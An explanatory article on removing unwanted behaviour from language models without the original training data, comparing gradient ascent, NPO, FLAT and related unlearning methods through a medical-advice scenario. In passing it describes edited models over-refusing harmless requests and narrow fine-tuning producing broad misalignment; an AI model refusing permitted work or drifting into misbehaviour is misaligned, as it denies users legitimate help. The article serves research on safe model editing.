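# Editing a model's behavior safely when the original training data is unavailable

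## The problem: many possible edits fit the same bad examples

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and its abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Developers often want to remove one thing from a trained model, such as a harmful habit or dangerous knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Research on this task goes by several names, including machine unlearning, model editing and safety fine-tuning. Most methods assume that whoever makes the edit still has data similar to what gave the model its other abilities, but very often nobody outside the company that built the model has it.

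Suppose a developer runs a health-information service on an open-weight chat model (one whose weights anyone can download), and the model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. The developer has 500 examples of such advice and no other data. This situation is plausible. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) had physicians grade 888 answers from four chatbots. Meta's Llama was the only open-weight model of the four. The physicians rated 43.2% of its answers problematic and 13% unsafe, meaning that a patient who acted on them could be harmed. Almost all of the answers date from late 2024, and newer models may well do better, but even at a small fraction of that 13% rate, a busy service would soon collect 500 failures.

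### What the developer has and lacks

With the weights, the developer can run the model on any input, sample as much text from it as the computing budget allows, train it further, and keep a frozen copy of the original for comparison. The developer can also use public text such as encyclopedias and web pages.

The developer doesn't have the training mixture (the huge body of text from which the model first learned) or the post-training data (the example conversations and ratings that turned a text predictor into a chat assistant). The developer also has no list of the model's abilities, and probably nobody does. In *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025) call this the data-oblivious setting, where the trained model is the only information available about how it was trained.

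Secrecy is the most obvious reason for the gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged 30. IBM scored 95, which shows that companies can choose to disclose much more. But companies can meet many of the data indicators by describing their data, so a high score doesn't mean the data is available for others to train on.

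Even a company willing to share its training data would face other obstacles. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) observes that developers assemble training corpora under mixed licenses, consents and contracts. A right to train on a text need not include a right to pass it on. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) adds privacy and storage as obstacles. Size is another. According to *CURaTE* (2026), the data worth preserving is too large for unlearning methods to train on in full, so they use a small subset even when they have access to all of it.

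### How training changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Next-token training runs the model over real text and computes a loss at each position: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with probability 0.5 costs 0.69, and a token with probability 0.01 costs 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Training moves every weight a small step the other way and repeats. With $\theta$ for the weights, $D$ for the training text and $p_\theta(x)$ for the probability of a whole string, this first stage of training, or pretraining, minimizes

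$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right].$$

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same machinery to pairs of a prompt $x$ and a wanted answer $y$. It starts from the already trained weights and counts the loss only on the answer, $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$. (Gradient ascent runs the process backwards and raises the loss on unwanted answers.)

The fine-tuning loss depends only on the pairs. Because all of the model's abilities share the same weights, a step that improves performance on the pairs can damage an unrelated ability, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. When Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18, an image classifier, on other image collections, its accuracy on the original task dropped from 69.8% to 19.6%. This is an extreme case, and the figure may not apply to language models, but fine-tuning can have broad effects on them too. In *Persona Features Control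 Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning on incorrect advice in a single field, such as health, produced bad behavior across a broad set of questions.

### Measuring the drift

To measure how far an edited model has moved from the original, researchers mostly use the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Suppose a user describes chest pain. The original model advises calling an ambulance with probability 0.9 and resting at home with probability 0.1, while the edited model splits evenly between the two. Forward KL takes the logarithm of the ratio of the original model's probability to the edited model's for each outcome, and averages using the original model's probabilities:

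$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.37.$$

Reverse KL swaps the two models, so the edited model's probabilities do the weighting:

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.51.$$

Forward and reverse KL are both zero only when the two distributions agree. Forward KL grows without limit as the edited model's probability of something the original model did approaches zero, so it is well suited to detecting lost behavior.

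### The ideal objective, and why nobody can compute it

Let $\theta^*$ be the weights of the original model and $\theta$ those of the edited model. Let $F$ be the forget set, here the 500 bad examples, and let $B_\theta(x)$ be some measure of how badly the edited model still behaves on one of them. Finally, let $Q$ be the distribution of all the inputs that the edit should leave alone. The developer would like to minimize

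$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim F}\left[B_\theta(x)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right],$$

where the number $\lambda$ sets how much preservation counts against removal. Bansal and Sanghavi (2026), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, write down a close relative, a fine-tuning loss plus a KL penalty over all possible strings, and remark at once that it is unclear how to calculate the penalty.

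The developer can measure the removal term by running the edited model on the 500 prompts. For any single input, the developer can also measure the preservation term by giving both models the same text and comparing their next-token probabilities. But the developer doesn't know which inputs to average over. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different strings of just 20 tokens, which is far too many to test. A few thousand random samples from $Q$ would be enough to estimate the average quite well, but the developer does not have $Q$, or the original training data that would have given a rough picture of it. Even random samples from $Q$ would barely register an ability that only one input in a million calls on, so the loss of such an ability could stay hidden.

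Research on unlearning usually fills the gap with a retain set, a collection of examples of what the model should keep doing. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) sets out the standard formulation, in which the forget set is part of the training data, the retain set is all the rest, and the method minimizes a loss on each. The medical developer cannot build that retain set because the training data is unpublished. The 500 examples may not even come from the training data. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that the same may be true of forget sets in much research on large pretrained models. The developer could make a retain set by hand, but Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) warn in *SHRED* that this pulls the model towards whichever domain the developer chooses. Every method therefore replaces the preservation term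 with something else and assumes that the replacement tracks $Q$.

Checking the edited model has the same problem. Research in this area often uses two tests, MMLU and GSM8K. MMLU roughly measures general knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to anatomy. GSM8K contains school math word problems that take several steps to solve. Steady scores on both are evidence that the edit preserved the model's behavior on similar inputs, but rather weak evidence about its behavior elsewhere.

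### Why the bad examples do not settle the edit

Several different edits could score perfectly on the forget set, meaning the model no longer gives dangerous advice on any of the 500 prompts. The edited model might now give correct advice. But it might instead refuse every medical question, or anything that mentions a drug, including a request to summarize a detective novel about a poisoning. Or it might produce gibberish whenever a user describes a symptom.

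Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove a version of this point for a stricter task, in which an editor must delete certain training examples and match a model retrained without them. In their simplest case, a learner receives labeled numbers and returns the smallest one with a positive label. A dataset with positives at 3, 5 and 8 and another with positives at 3, 20 and 31 both yield the model "3". After the 3 is deleted, retraining gives 5 for the first dataset and 20 for the second. An editor who sees only the model and the deletion request has the same information in both cases, so its output must follow the same distribution and cannot be close to both 5 and 20. The unavoidable error grows at least logarithmically with the number of datasets that yield the same model before deletion but different models after retraining. For the hard-margin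 support vector machine, a standard classifier, no finite error bound holds across all datasets, even when only one example is deleted.

To support such deletions of up to $m$ examples, the threshold learner would need to store roughly $m$ times the information it normally keeps. In a construction with ridge regression, a common way of fitting a linear model, the fitted coefficients are zero for every dataset in the family, so the model contains none of the information the editor would need.

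These are worst-case results about small learners, and Radić and colleagues leave open whether they apply to modern architectures. A large language model stores a great deal about its training data, possibly enough for many deletions. The medical developer also has the original model and wants the edited model to be close to it, rather than to a retrained one. So the theorem does not show that the developer must fail. As in the theorem, though, the same weights and the same bad examples are compatible with different correct edits, and something else has to determine which one is right. Where forget-only methods have worked, Radić and colleagues attribute the success to an easy request, a locally stable model, a stand-in for the missing data, or a looser standard of success.

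When an edit targets a behavior, the first ambiguity is what that behavior includes. Triantafillou and colleagues note that a partial set of examples does not uniquely specify the behavior it comes from. Yoon and colleagues ask whether an edit to remove help with bomb-making should block only step-by-step instructions or also broadly relevant chemistry. Examples of what to keep answer this question at least in part, which no number of bomb-making examples can do. For this reason, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that the retain set defines the effective forget set.

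Their experiments give this some support. They removed knowledge of the *Challenger* disaster from a small Llama model using two different training collections and the same method, gradient ascent on the forget set plus ordinary training on a retain set. The original model answered 51.1% of the questions it was supposed to keep answering. After training on the older collection it answered 23.8%, and after training on the newer one, which had a carefully drawn boundary, it answered 45.2%. The newer collection also changed the forget examples, so the improvement can't be attributed to the retain set alone. Not every method improved on these questions. One scored about 40% with either collection, although it forgot far more thoroughly with the newer one.

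### Three kinds of edit

What belongs in $Q$, and what counts as having removed the behavior, depends on the purpose of the edit.

Safety fine-tuning is meant to make a model decline or properly handle all harmful requests. It succeeds if the model gives unsafe answers less often and stays as useful as before, which includes answering harmless requests that merely sound alarming. Refusing those is called over-refusal. *DualOptim+* (2026) treats the task as a form of unlearning and measures safety, usefulness and over-refusal. Its training mix contains 2,000 safety instructions and 20,000 general ones, or ten examples of what to keep for each example of what to change. The medical developer has only examples of what to change.

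Removing a concept or a body of knowledge has, in principle, a more demanding standard. Triantafillou and colleagues define it as matching a reference model that never trained on any instance of the concept, including instances absent from the forget set. The edited model must keep everything the reference model would know. Nobody can build that model in the data-oblivious setting, so in practice researchers often settle for lower accuracy on questions about the topic, which a model can also reach by refusing to answer. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the related technique of knowledge editing installs a chosen replacement, while unlearning need not replace what it removes. Removal would not suit the medical developer, because the model needs its knowledge of drugs and diseases to give good advice.

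Behavior patching aims to correct a specific failure in a model, and is named after the small fixes that software developers release between major versions. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tests such patches using 400 harmful answers that eight models gave. It surrounds each offending prompt with 29 neighbors. Nineteen are harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, which the patched model should refuse along with the original prompt. The other ten are harmless prompts that the model should answer; five share the structure of the original and five reuse its alarming words. The paper tests four methods that adjust a model's internal activity while it runs and leave the weights unchanged. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, could stay almost the same even when refusals of the harmless neighbors became a severe problem. Weight edits may behave differently,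 but the result shows that a general knowledge test can reveal little about damage close to the target.

### What can stand in for the missing term

Methods for the data-oblivious setting differ mainly in what they substitute for the preservation term, and each substitute carries its own assumption about $Q$:

- A bounded loss on the bad examples assumes that a push which fades as the unwanted behavior disappears will stop before it does much harm elsewhere.
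- Limits on the weights assume that a small movement of the weights means a small change in behavior.
- Protected activation directions, patterns of internal activity that the edit must leave alone, assume that ordinary public text uses the same patterns as the abilities worth keeping.
- Text generated by the original model assumes that its samples cover what it can do.
- Distillation from the frozen original assumes that the prompts on which the developer compares the two models resemble those that users will send.

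## Training on the unwanted examples alone

The simplest edit that uses the forget set and nothing else is gradient ascent, the reverse of ordinary fine-tuning. With $y$ for a bad answer to the prompt $x$, it minimizes

$$L_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\left[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

The reversed loss has no lower limit, unlike the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which would reach its minimum of zero if the model were certain of the wanted answer. A bad answer contributes −13.8 to the reversed loss when its probability is one in a million and −27.6 when it is one in a trillion, and training can always push the loss lower. Nothing in the formula shows when the model has forgotten enough. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) concludes that methods of this kind have no target, so the amount of training determines the outcome.

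### Why gradient ascent collapses

Gradient ascent pushes harder against a bad answer as the answer becomes less likely, so it pushes hardest on what the model has already forgotten. A language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If a token has probability $p$, the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to that token's logit is $1-p$. For a bad token, this gradient is 0.1 when the token's probability is 0.9 and rises to 0.99 when the probability has fallen to 0.01.

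In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) analyze gradient ascent on logistic regression, a simple classifier. If the forget set has no more examples than the inputs have dimensions, and the inputs are nearly at right angles, the distance between the edited and original weights grows in proportion to the number of training steps. A language model doesn't meet these conditions, but it behaves similarly in experiments. When Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat, they saw what they named catastrophic collapse: forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, general ability dropped quickly towards zero, and the model began to produce gibberish.

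In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a small Llama model that had undergone gradient ascent repeated the word "always" when asked about the professions of an invented author's parents. The automatic metrics scored this as perfect forgetting. The damage extends to unrelated skills. In *FIT to Forget* (2026), Llama-2-7B-chat scored 27% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 0% on GSM8K after gradient ascent on 300 deletion requests in a row. The reference model scored 47% and 27%.

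A multiple-choice test can also miss the collapse almost entirely. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove facts about ten famous people from Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell only from 63.4% to 57.2%. But when an automatic judge compared its open-ended answers with the original model's, the edited model had a win rate of 0.01, where 0.5 would mean equal quality. MMLU only checks which listed option the model gives the highest probability, so a model that can no longer write a sentence may still score well.

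Stopping early helps if the developer knows when to stop. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, forgetting peaked at the sixth training step and then declined sharply, and the best stopping point varied between tasks without a clear pattern. To find it, the developer would have to measure collateral damage during training, which is difficult without the original data. *Confess What You Know* (2026) reports that gradient ascent on text the model never memorized erases nothing and adds collateral damage. The model itself generated the medical developer's examples, so they are probably safer in this respect than bad examples collected elsewhere.

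### Negative Preference Optimization

Zhang and colleagues derive a gentler loss from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common way of training chat models on human choices. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. Let $r(y)=p_\theta(y\mid x)/p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)$ be the ratio of the edited model's probability for an answer to the original model's. The DPO loss is

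$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log r(y^+)-\beta\log r(y^-)\big)\right],$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains ground on the rejected one.

The medical developer has only rejected answers. Deleting the term for the preferred answer, and doubling the result for convenience, gives Negative Preference Optimization (NPO):

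$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(-\beta\log r)\right]=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Since $r$ cannot be negative, this loss cannot fall below zero. Differentiating it gives the gradient-ascent gradient for each example, multiplied by a weight:

$$W=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}.$$

At the start the two models are identical, so $r=1$, $W=1$, and NPO's gradient is the same size as gradient ascent's. With $\beta=0.1$, when $\log r$ falls to −20, $r^{\beta}$ is $e^{-2}\approx0.135$ and the weight is about 0.24. At −50 the weight is about 0.013, so the example has nearly stopped contributing.

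These log-ratios are large because $r$ compares whole answers. In an answer of 100 tokens, a log-ratio of −20 means each token has kept, on average, 82% of its original probability, and −50 means 61%. NPO's weight can therefore lose most of its value on a long answer while the individual tokens are still fairly likely. A larger $\beta$ makes the weight fall sooner. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

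In the same logistic-regression setting, Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves the weights by a distance that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. With every constant set to one, 1,000 steps would move the weights 1,000 units from their original values under gradient ascent and about 7 under NPO. NPO makes the drift much slower but doesn't stop it, because the logarithm keeps growing and the weight $W$ never quite reaches zero.

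The evidence for NPO dates from 2024 and comes mostly from TOFU, a benchmark built on 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200, try to make it forget some of them, and compare it with a model trained only on the rest. Forgetting counts as meaningful if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two models on questions about the forgotten authors (p > 0.05). When the goal was to forget 5% of the authors, only NPO-based methods passed.

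But the most impressive results also used a retain set, which covered the authors the model was meant to remember. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO with a retain loss both passed the test and kept most of the model's general ability. The successful runs that forgot 50% and 90% of the authors gave the retain loss 5 and 12 times the weight of the forget loss. A moderate amount of retain loss also improved the forgetting. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retained examples preserve the style and structure of an answer, so the model learns to give a fluent wrong answer instead of gibberish. NPO did beat gradient ascent in a small synthetic classification task where neither used retain data, so some of the improvement comes from the NPO loss itself. It is less clear how well that loss works alone on a language model, and later tests were not encouraging.

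### Giving the model something else to produce

Gradient ascent and NPO train the model away from a bad answer without specifying a replacement. *LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with Only Forget Data* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces FLAT, which pairs each bad answer with a template answer, usually a version of "I don't know", and trains the model towards the template and away from the bad answer. FLAT uses no retain data, and unlike NPO it doesn't need the original model for comparison during training.

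Let $P_\theta(x,y)$ be the average probability that the model gives to the tokens of an answer, each in turn, given the tokens before it. FLAT comes in several versions, each based on a different measure of the distance between two distributions. The version based on total variation minimizes

$$\tfrac12\tanh P_\theta(x,y_{\text{bad}})-\tfrac12\tanh P_\theta(x,y_{\text{template}}).$$

An average probability lies between 0 and 1, so the loss lies between about −0.38 and 0.38. Because the loss uses probabilities rather than their logarithms, its gradient with respect to a bad token's logit contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This factor vanishes as $p$ approaches zero, whereas the gradient used in gradient ascent approaches its maximum size.

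This works well on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-2.7B, an older and fairly small model, on text from *Harry Potter* and then tried to make it forget 400 passages. Gradient ascent raised the model's perplexity (a measure of surprise, where lower is better) on Wikipedia text from about 16 to about $10^{71}$. FLAT left it at about 16 and hardly changed average accuracy on nine benchmarks. But FLAT produced only modest forgetting. Its best version narrowed the gap between the edited model and a model not trained on the book, measured by how much their output overlapped with the real text, only from 1.53 to 1.32. NPO narrowed the gap to 1.26 but raised perplexity on Wikipedia text to about 20.

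MUSE is a harder test, in which a model must forget one set of BBC news articles and remember another. Wang and colleagues asked questions about both sets and scored how closely the answers matched the correct ones:

| Model | Forgotten news | Retained news |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Trained without the forget set | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 |
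| NPO with a retain loss | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| FLAT, total variation | 13.6 | 31.8 |
| FLAT, Jensen-Shannon | 36.2 | 38.5 |
| FLAT, Pearson | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| FLAT, KL | 0.0 | 0.0 |

NPO without retain data destroyed as much knowledge as gradient ascent did, despite its bounded loss. Two of the four versions of FLAT kept more than half of the knowledge the model was meant to keep, which is a real improvement for a method that uses no retain data. The other two kept almost none of it. All four trained on the same bad examples, and a developer who looked only at the forget set would probably choose one of the two most destructive versions, because they scored lowest on that set.

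The choice of template also matters. On TOFU, replacing "I don't know" with ordinary unrelated answers raised a Llama-2 model's score on the retained authors from 0.88 to 0.96, but made the model forget the unwanted examples less well. For the medical developer, "I don't know" would teach the model to withhold advice on the subjects its users ask about. Correct advice would be a better template, but a qualified person would have to write 500 pieces of it.

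The original model could write the replacements itself. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, propose Distributional Dispreference Optimization, which puts the average of $K$ answers generated by the model in the place of DPO's preferred answer. In the simplified form that they used in their experiments, the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log r(y_i)-\alpha\log r(y^-)\right)\right],$$

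where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the loss penalizes the bad answer. Averaging over several answers limits the harm if one of them is bad too.

Duan and colleagues tested this on Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, with about 14,000 harmful answers and 11 generated answers for each. Judged by GPT-4, the edited model had a win rate of 61.8% against the original. When they left out the generated answers, which reduces the loss to the NPO form, the win rate was 34.3%, and with gradient ascent it was 20.1%. MMLU stayed at about 39% throughout. A separate helpfulness score fell from −11.9 to −13.2, a drop they acknowledge is not negligible.

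People label only the negative examples, but the method also learns from generated replacement answers. Duan and colleagues generated these answers with added instructions, including moral ones. Without those instructions, the win rate fell to 21.8% and the model was almost as harmful as before. Much of the information about what a good answer looks like therefore came from the instructions and the model's ability to follow them.

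JensUn, the method that Singh and colleagues introduce, also trains towards a fixed refusal, "No idea", repeated to the length of the original answer. It measures the distance to that target with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with the midpoint $M=\frac12(P+Q)$, this is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

Because each distribution makes up half of the midpoint, the divergence can never exceed $\ln 2\approx0.69$ per token.

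Singh and colleagues attribute the method's advantage mainly to the start of training. If the original model gives the first token of the refusal a probability $q$, the total size of the gradient across all the logits is $2(1-q)$ for the KL divergence and $q(1-q)\ln\frac{1+q}{q}$ for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. At $q=0.001$ these are about 2 and 0.007. The KL loss makes its largest changes at the start, when the edited model still matches the original and a retain loss has zero gradient. The Jensen-Shannon loss makes small changes at first, which leaves time for the retain loss to take effect.

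This explanation assumes a retain loss, and JensUn has one, which penalizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the edited and original models on a retain set. To remove facts about five little-known historical events from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Singh and colleagues trained on 400 retain questions about the same events. Accuracy on the forgotten facts fell from 76% to 0%, counting a fact as remembered if the model answered any rephrasing of the question correctly. Accuracy on the retained facts fell only from 60.1% to 56.0%, and the win rate was 0.48. In a longer run, later fine-tuning on unrelated data brought accuracy on the forgotten facts back to only 3%, compared with 48% for a combination of gradient ascent and a retain loss.

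The experiment on famous people is closer to the medical developer's situation, because its training and test retain sets had nothing in common. JensUn reduced accuracy on the retained test questions by almost a third, from 60.8% to 42.4%. MMLU and the win rate stayed level, so they didn't reflect this loss of neighboring knowledge that the training retain set didn't cover. JensUn++, a later version by Peleg and colleagues, still uses a retain loss and adjusts its balance with the forget loss during training.

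### Where the probability goes

Bounding a loss limits how strongly it lowers an answer's probability, but doesn't determine which other answers become more likely. Some must, because the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a user describes chest pain and the model has only three possible answers. It advises taking an antacid with probability 0.5, lying down for an hour with probability 0.4, and calling an ambulance with probability 0.1. The forget set contains the antacid answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, let gradient ascent adjust the three logits directly, with a step size of 2. Each step lowers the antacid logit by $2(1-p)$ and raises each of the others by $2p$, using that answer's own probability, so the likelier alternative gets the larger boost:

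| | Antacid | Lie down | Ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| After one step | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| After two steps | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The edit has removed the antacid answer, but the model is now more dangerous. Nearly all the lost probability went to the other bad answer, and the second step also made the good answer less likely. NPO with $\beta=0.1$ would give almost the same result, because its weight in the second step is still 0.94. For a single example, the weight changes the length of each step but not its direction. In a real network, the step would also change the answers to other prompts.

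*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a squeezing effect, in which gradient ascent moves most of the probability it takes from the penalized answer to whichever other output was already the most likely. The effect gets stronger as the penalized answer becomes less likely, so continuing gradient ascent on examples the model has already forgotten is harmful even when the weights haven't moved far.

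In language models, the most likely alternative to a suppressed answer is often a paraphrase of it. Li and colleagues found that after NPO, a model no longer gave its original sentence about which language an invented author wrote in. It answered "She mainly writes in English", which was the fact it should have forgotten. A standard measure of word overlap had dropped from 1.00 to 0.20, so the edit looked successful. They propose penalizing the model's own most confident outputs along with the listed bad answer, which makes forgetting more thorough but assumes that those outputs are bad too. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) describes how suppressing too narrow a set of answers lets paraphrases through, while suppressing too broad a set removes answers that should stay. If the medical model's next most likely answer is the correct one, penalizing it would make the model worse.

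Adding a preferred answer doesn't always solve the problem. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied DPO, whose loss is bounded and includes a preferred answer and a comparison with the original model. DPO rewards only the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so the loss can fall while both become less likely, which the paper calls likelihood displacement. In one experiment, they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely.

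They trace this to the vectors the model uses to score tokens. A training step moves the model's internal state along the difference between the vector for "No" and the vector for "Never". What the two vectors share, presumably the sense of negation, largely cancels out, and the remainder can point towards "Yes".

The same thing happened in safety training whose only aim was to make models refuse unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues had two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each write two answers to every prompt in a collection of such requests. They marked refusals as preferred and broke ties with a reward model, which scores the quality of answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO was mostly raising the probability of one refusal relative to another. After training, Gemma's refusal rate had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from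 74.4% to 33.4%.

The medical developer would be penalizing dangerous advice, not refusals, so the edit might not backfire in the same way. But these figures show that a bounded loss, a frozen reference and a preferred answer together are not enough to control which answers gain probability. The remedies that worked gave the models a clearer training signal. Adding a loss that directly raises the preferred answer's probability prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose two answers were least alike, as measured by the model's internal activations, raised refusal rates even more.

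### The case for negative feedback

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues that negative examples are structurally superior to positive ones, which suggests that they should be enough on their own. According to Cheng, preferences between answers depend on the user, the context and many interacting qualities, so no finite set of comparisons can capture them, whereas errors are separate, checkable and finite in number. Each prohibition rules out more answers without readmitting any that were already excluded. After enough prohibitions, Cheng expects the remaining answers to be approximately acceptable and the model's probability to concentrate around correct ones. Cheng offers no new experiments, but cites NPO and Distributional Dispreference Optimization among the evidence.

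The best evidence for this view comes from training on math problems. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had models attempt 7,500 problems and trained them only by penalizing their wrong answers. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, then solved 94.0% of the test problems on the first attempt, compared with 93.9% when trained with GRPO, a standard method that also rewards right answers. Penalizing errors also preserved the variety of the model's answers, while training only on correct answers reduced it.

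Negative feedback alone can work very well, but Zhu and colleagues trained on fresh samples from the model as it changed. Once a wrong answer becomes rare, the model seldom produces it, so training seldom penalizes it again. If the probability moves to another wrong answer, the model soon produces that one, and an automatic checker catches it. The models also already knew a lot of mathematics, so the alternatives they favored were often right. *SPS* (2026), however, argues that penalizing unlikely answers in reinforcement learning concentrates probability on the single most likely one. Both findings may well be correct, since sampling mostly turns up answers that are still common, and the squeezing effect is weaker for those.

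Cheng's other evidence is weaker than it appears. NPO's strongest results relied on retain data, and Distributional Dispreference Optimization did much worse without its generated answers. The claim about prohibitions holds for a list of permitted answers but not for a model's probabilities. If the developer in the chest-pain example next penalized the advice to lie down, the antacid answer would become more likely again. Whether an answer is wrong can also depend on context, since doubling a dose may be right for one patient and dangerous for another. Cheng accepts that helpfulness and tone may need positive examples, and recommends negative ones for safety and factual accuracy.

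To follow the successful mathematics experiment, the medical developer would have to sample new answers after every round of training and have each one checked. No program can check medical advice as reliably as it can check a sum, and physicians are expensive. The 500 answers record the original model's errors, but after a few training steps the edited model's most likely errors may be different.

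## How an edit spreads beyond its target

An edit's effect on the model's answer to a prompt outside the forget set depends, to a first approximation, on the inner product of two gradients. The same calculation helps explain why models refuse more harmless requests after safety training, and why some get worse at math.

### The gradient inner-product rule

Let $\ell_x(\theta)$ be the model's loss on an input $x$ when its weights are $\theta$, and let $g_x$ be the gradient of that loss. One step of gradient ascent on a bad example $b$, with step size $\eta$, moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta+\eta g_b$. If the step is small, the loss on $x$ changes by roughly the gradient $g_x$ times the movement:

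$$\ell_x(\theta+\eta g_b)-\ell_x(\theta)\approx\eta\,(g_b\cdot g_x).$$

The inner product $g_b\cdot g_x$ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when the gradients point in similar directions and zero when they are at right angles. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights against the gradient, which flips the sign of the change in loss, so training on a wanted answer also lowers the loss on inputs with similar gradients.

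Suppose a model has only two weights, the gradient for the bad answer is (3, 4), and the step size is 0.01. The step raises the loss on the bad answer by 0.01 × 25 = 0.25, as intended. Three other answers, with invented gradients of the same length, change as follows:

| Other answer | Gradient | Inner product with (3, 4) | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose of the same drug (aligned) | (4, 3) | 24 | +0.24 |
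| School math problem (orthogonal) | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| Advice to call an ambulance (opposed) | (−4, −3) | −24 | −0.24 |

The edit lowers the probability of the correct dose almost as much as that of the bad answer. It doesn't affect the math problem, and it makes the advice to call an ambulance more likely.

The rule describes a single small step. Over many steps the gradients change, so a math problem that is safe at the start may not stay safe. The rule also leaves out curvature, which is how a gradient changes as the weights change. Curvature matters most for inputs on which the original model already does as well as it can, because their gradients are close to zero. *Confess What You Know*, which uses the rule to study gradient ascent, recomputes the inner products at every step and treats them as a guide to which inputs the edit will harm most, not as a forecast of the final loss.

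The formula needs the weights, the bad example and the other input, but none of the original training data. A developer can therefore check any input by computing one extra gradient, but has to think of the input first.

### Why related inputs have similar gradients

A neural network turns a prompt into activations, lists of numbers that represent features such as its topic or language. Take one layer, a matrix of weights $W$ that turns the activations $h_x$ into the output $Wh_x$, and let $e_x$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then $e_xh_x^\top$, and for two inputs

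$$g_b\cdot g_x=(e_b\cdot e_x)(h_b\cdot h_x).$$

In a full network, the inner product is the sum of terms like this over all layers and all pairs of positions in the two texts. Within each term, two inputs interfere only if their activations overlap and their losses push the output along the same line. A good and a bad answer about the dose of a blood thinner share nearly all their features, so a step against the bad one can easily disturb the good one.

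The medical developer needs this overlap because without it, an edit would fix the model's answers to the 500 listed prompts and leave its answers to every paraphrase as dangerous as before. But the features that spread the edit to paraphrases also spread it to similar harmless prompts.

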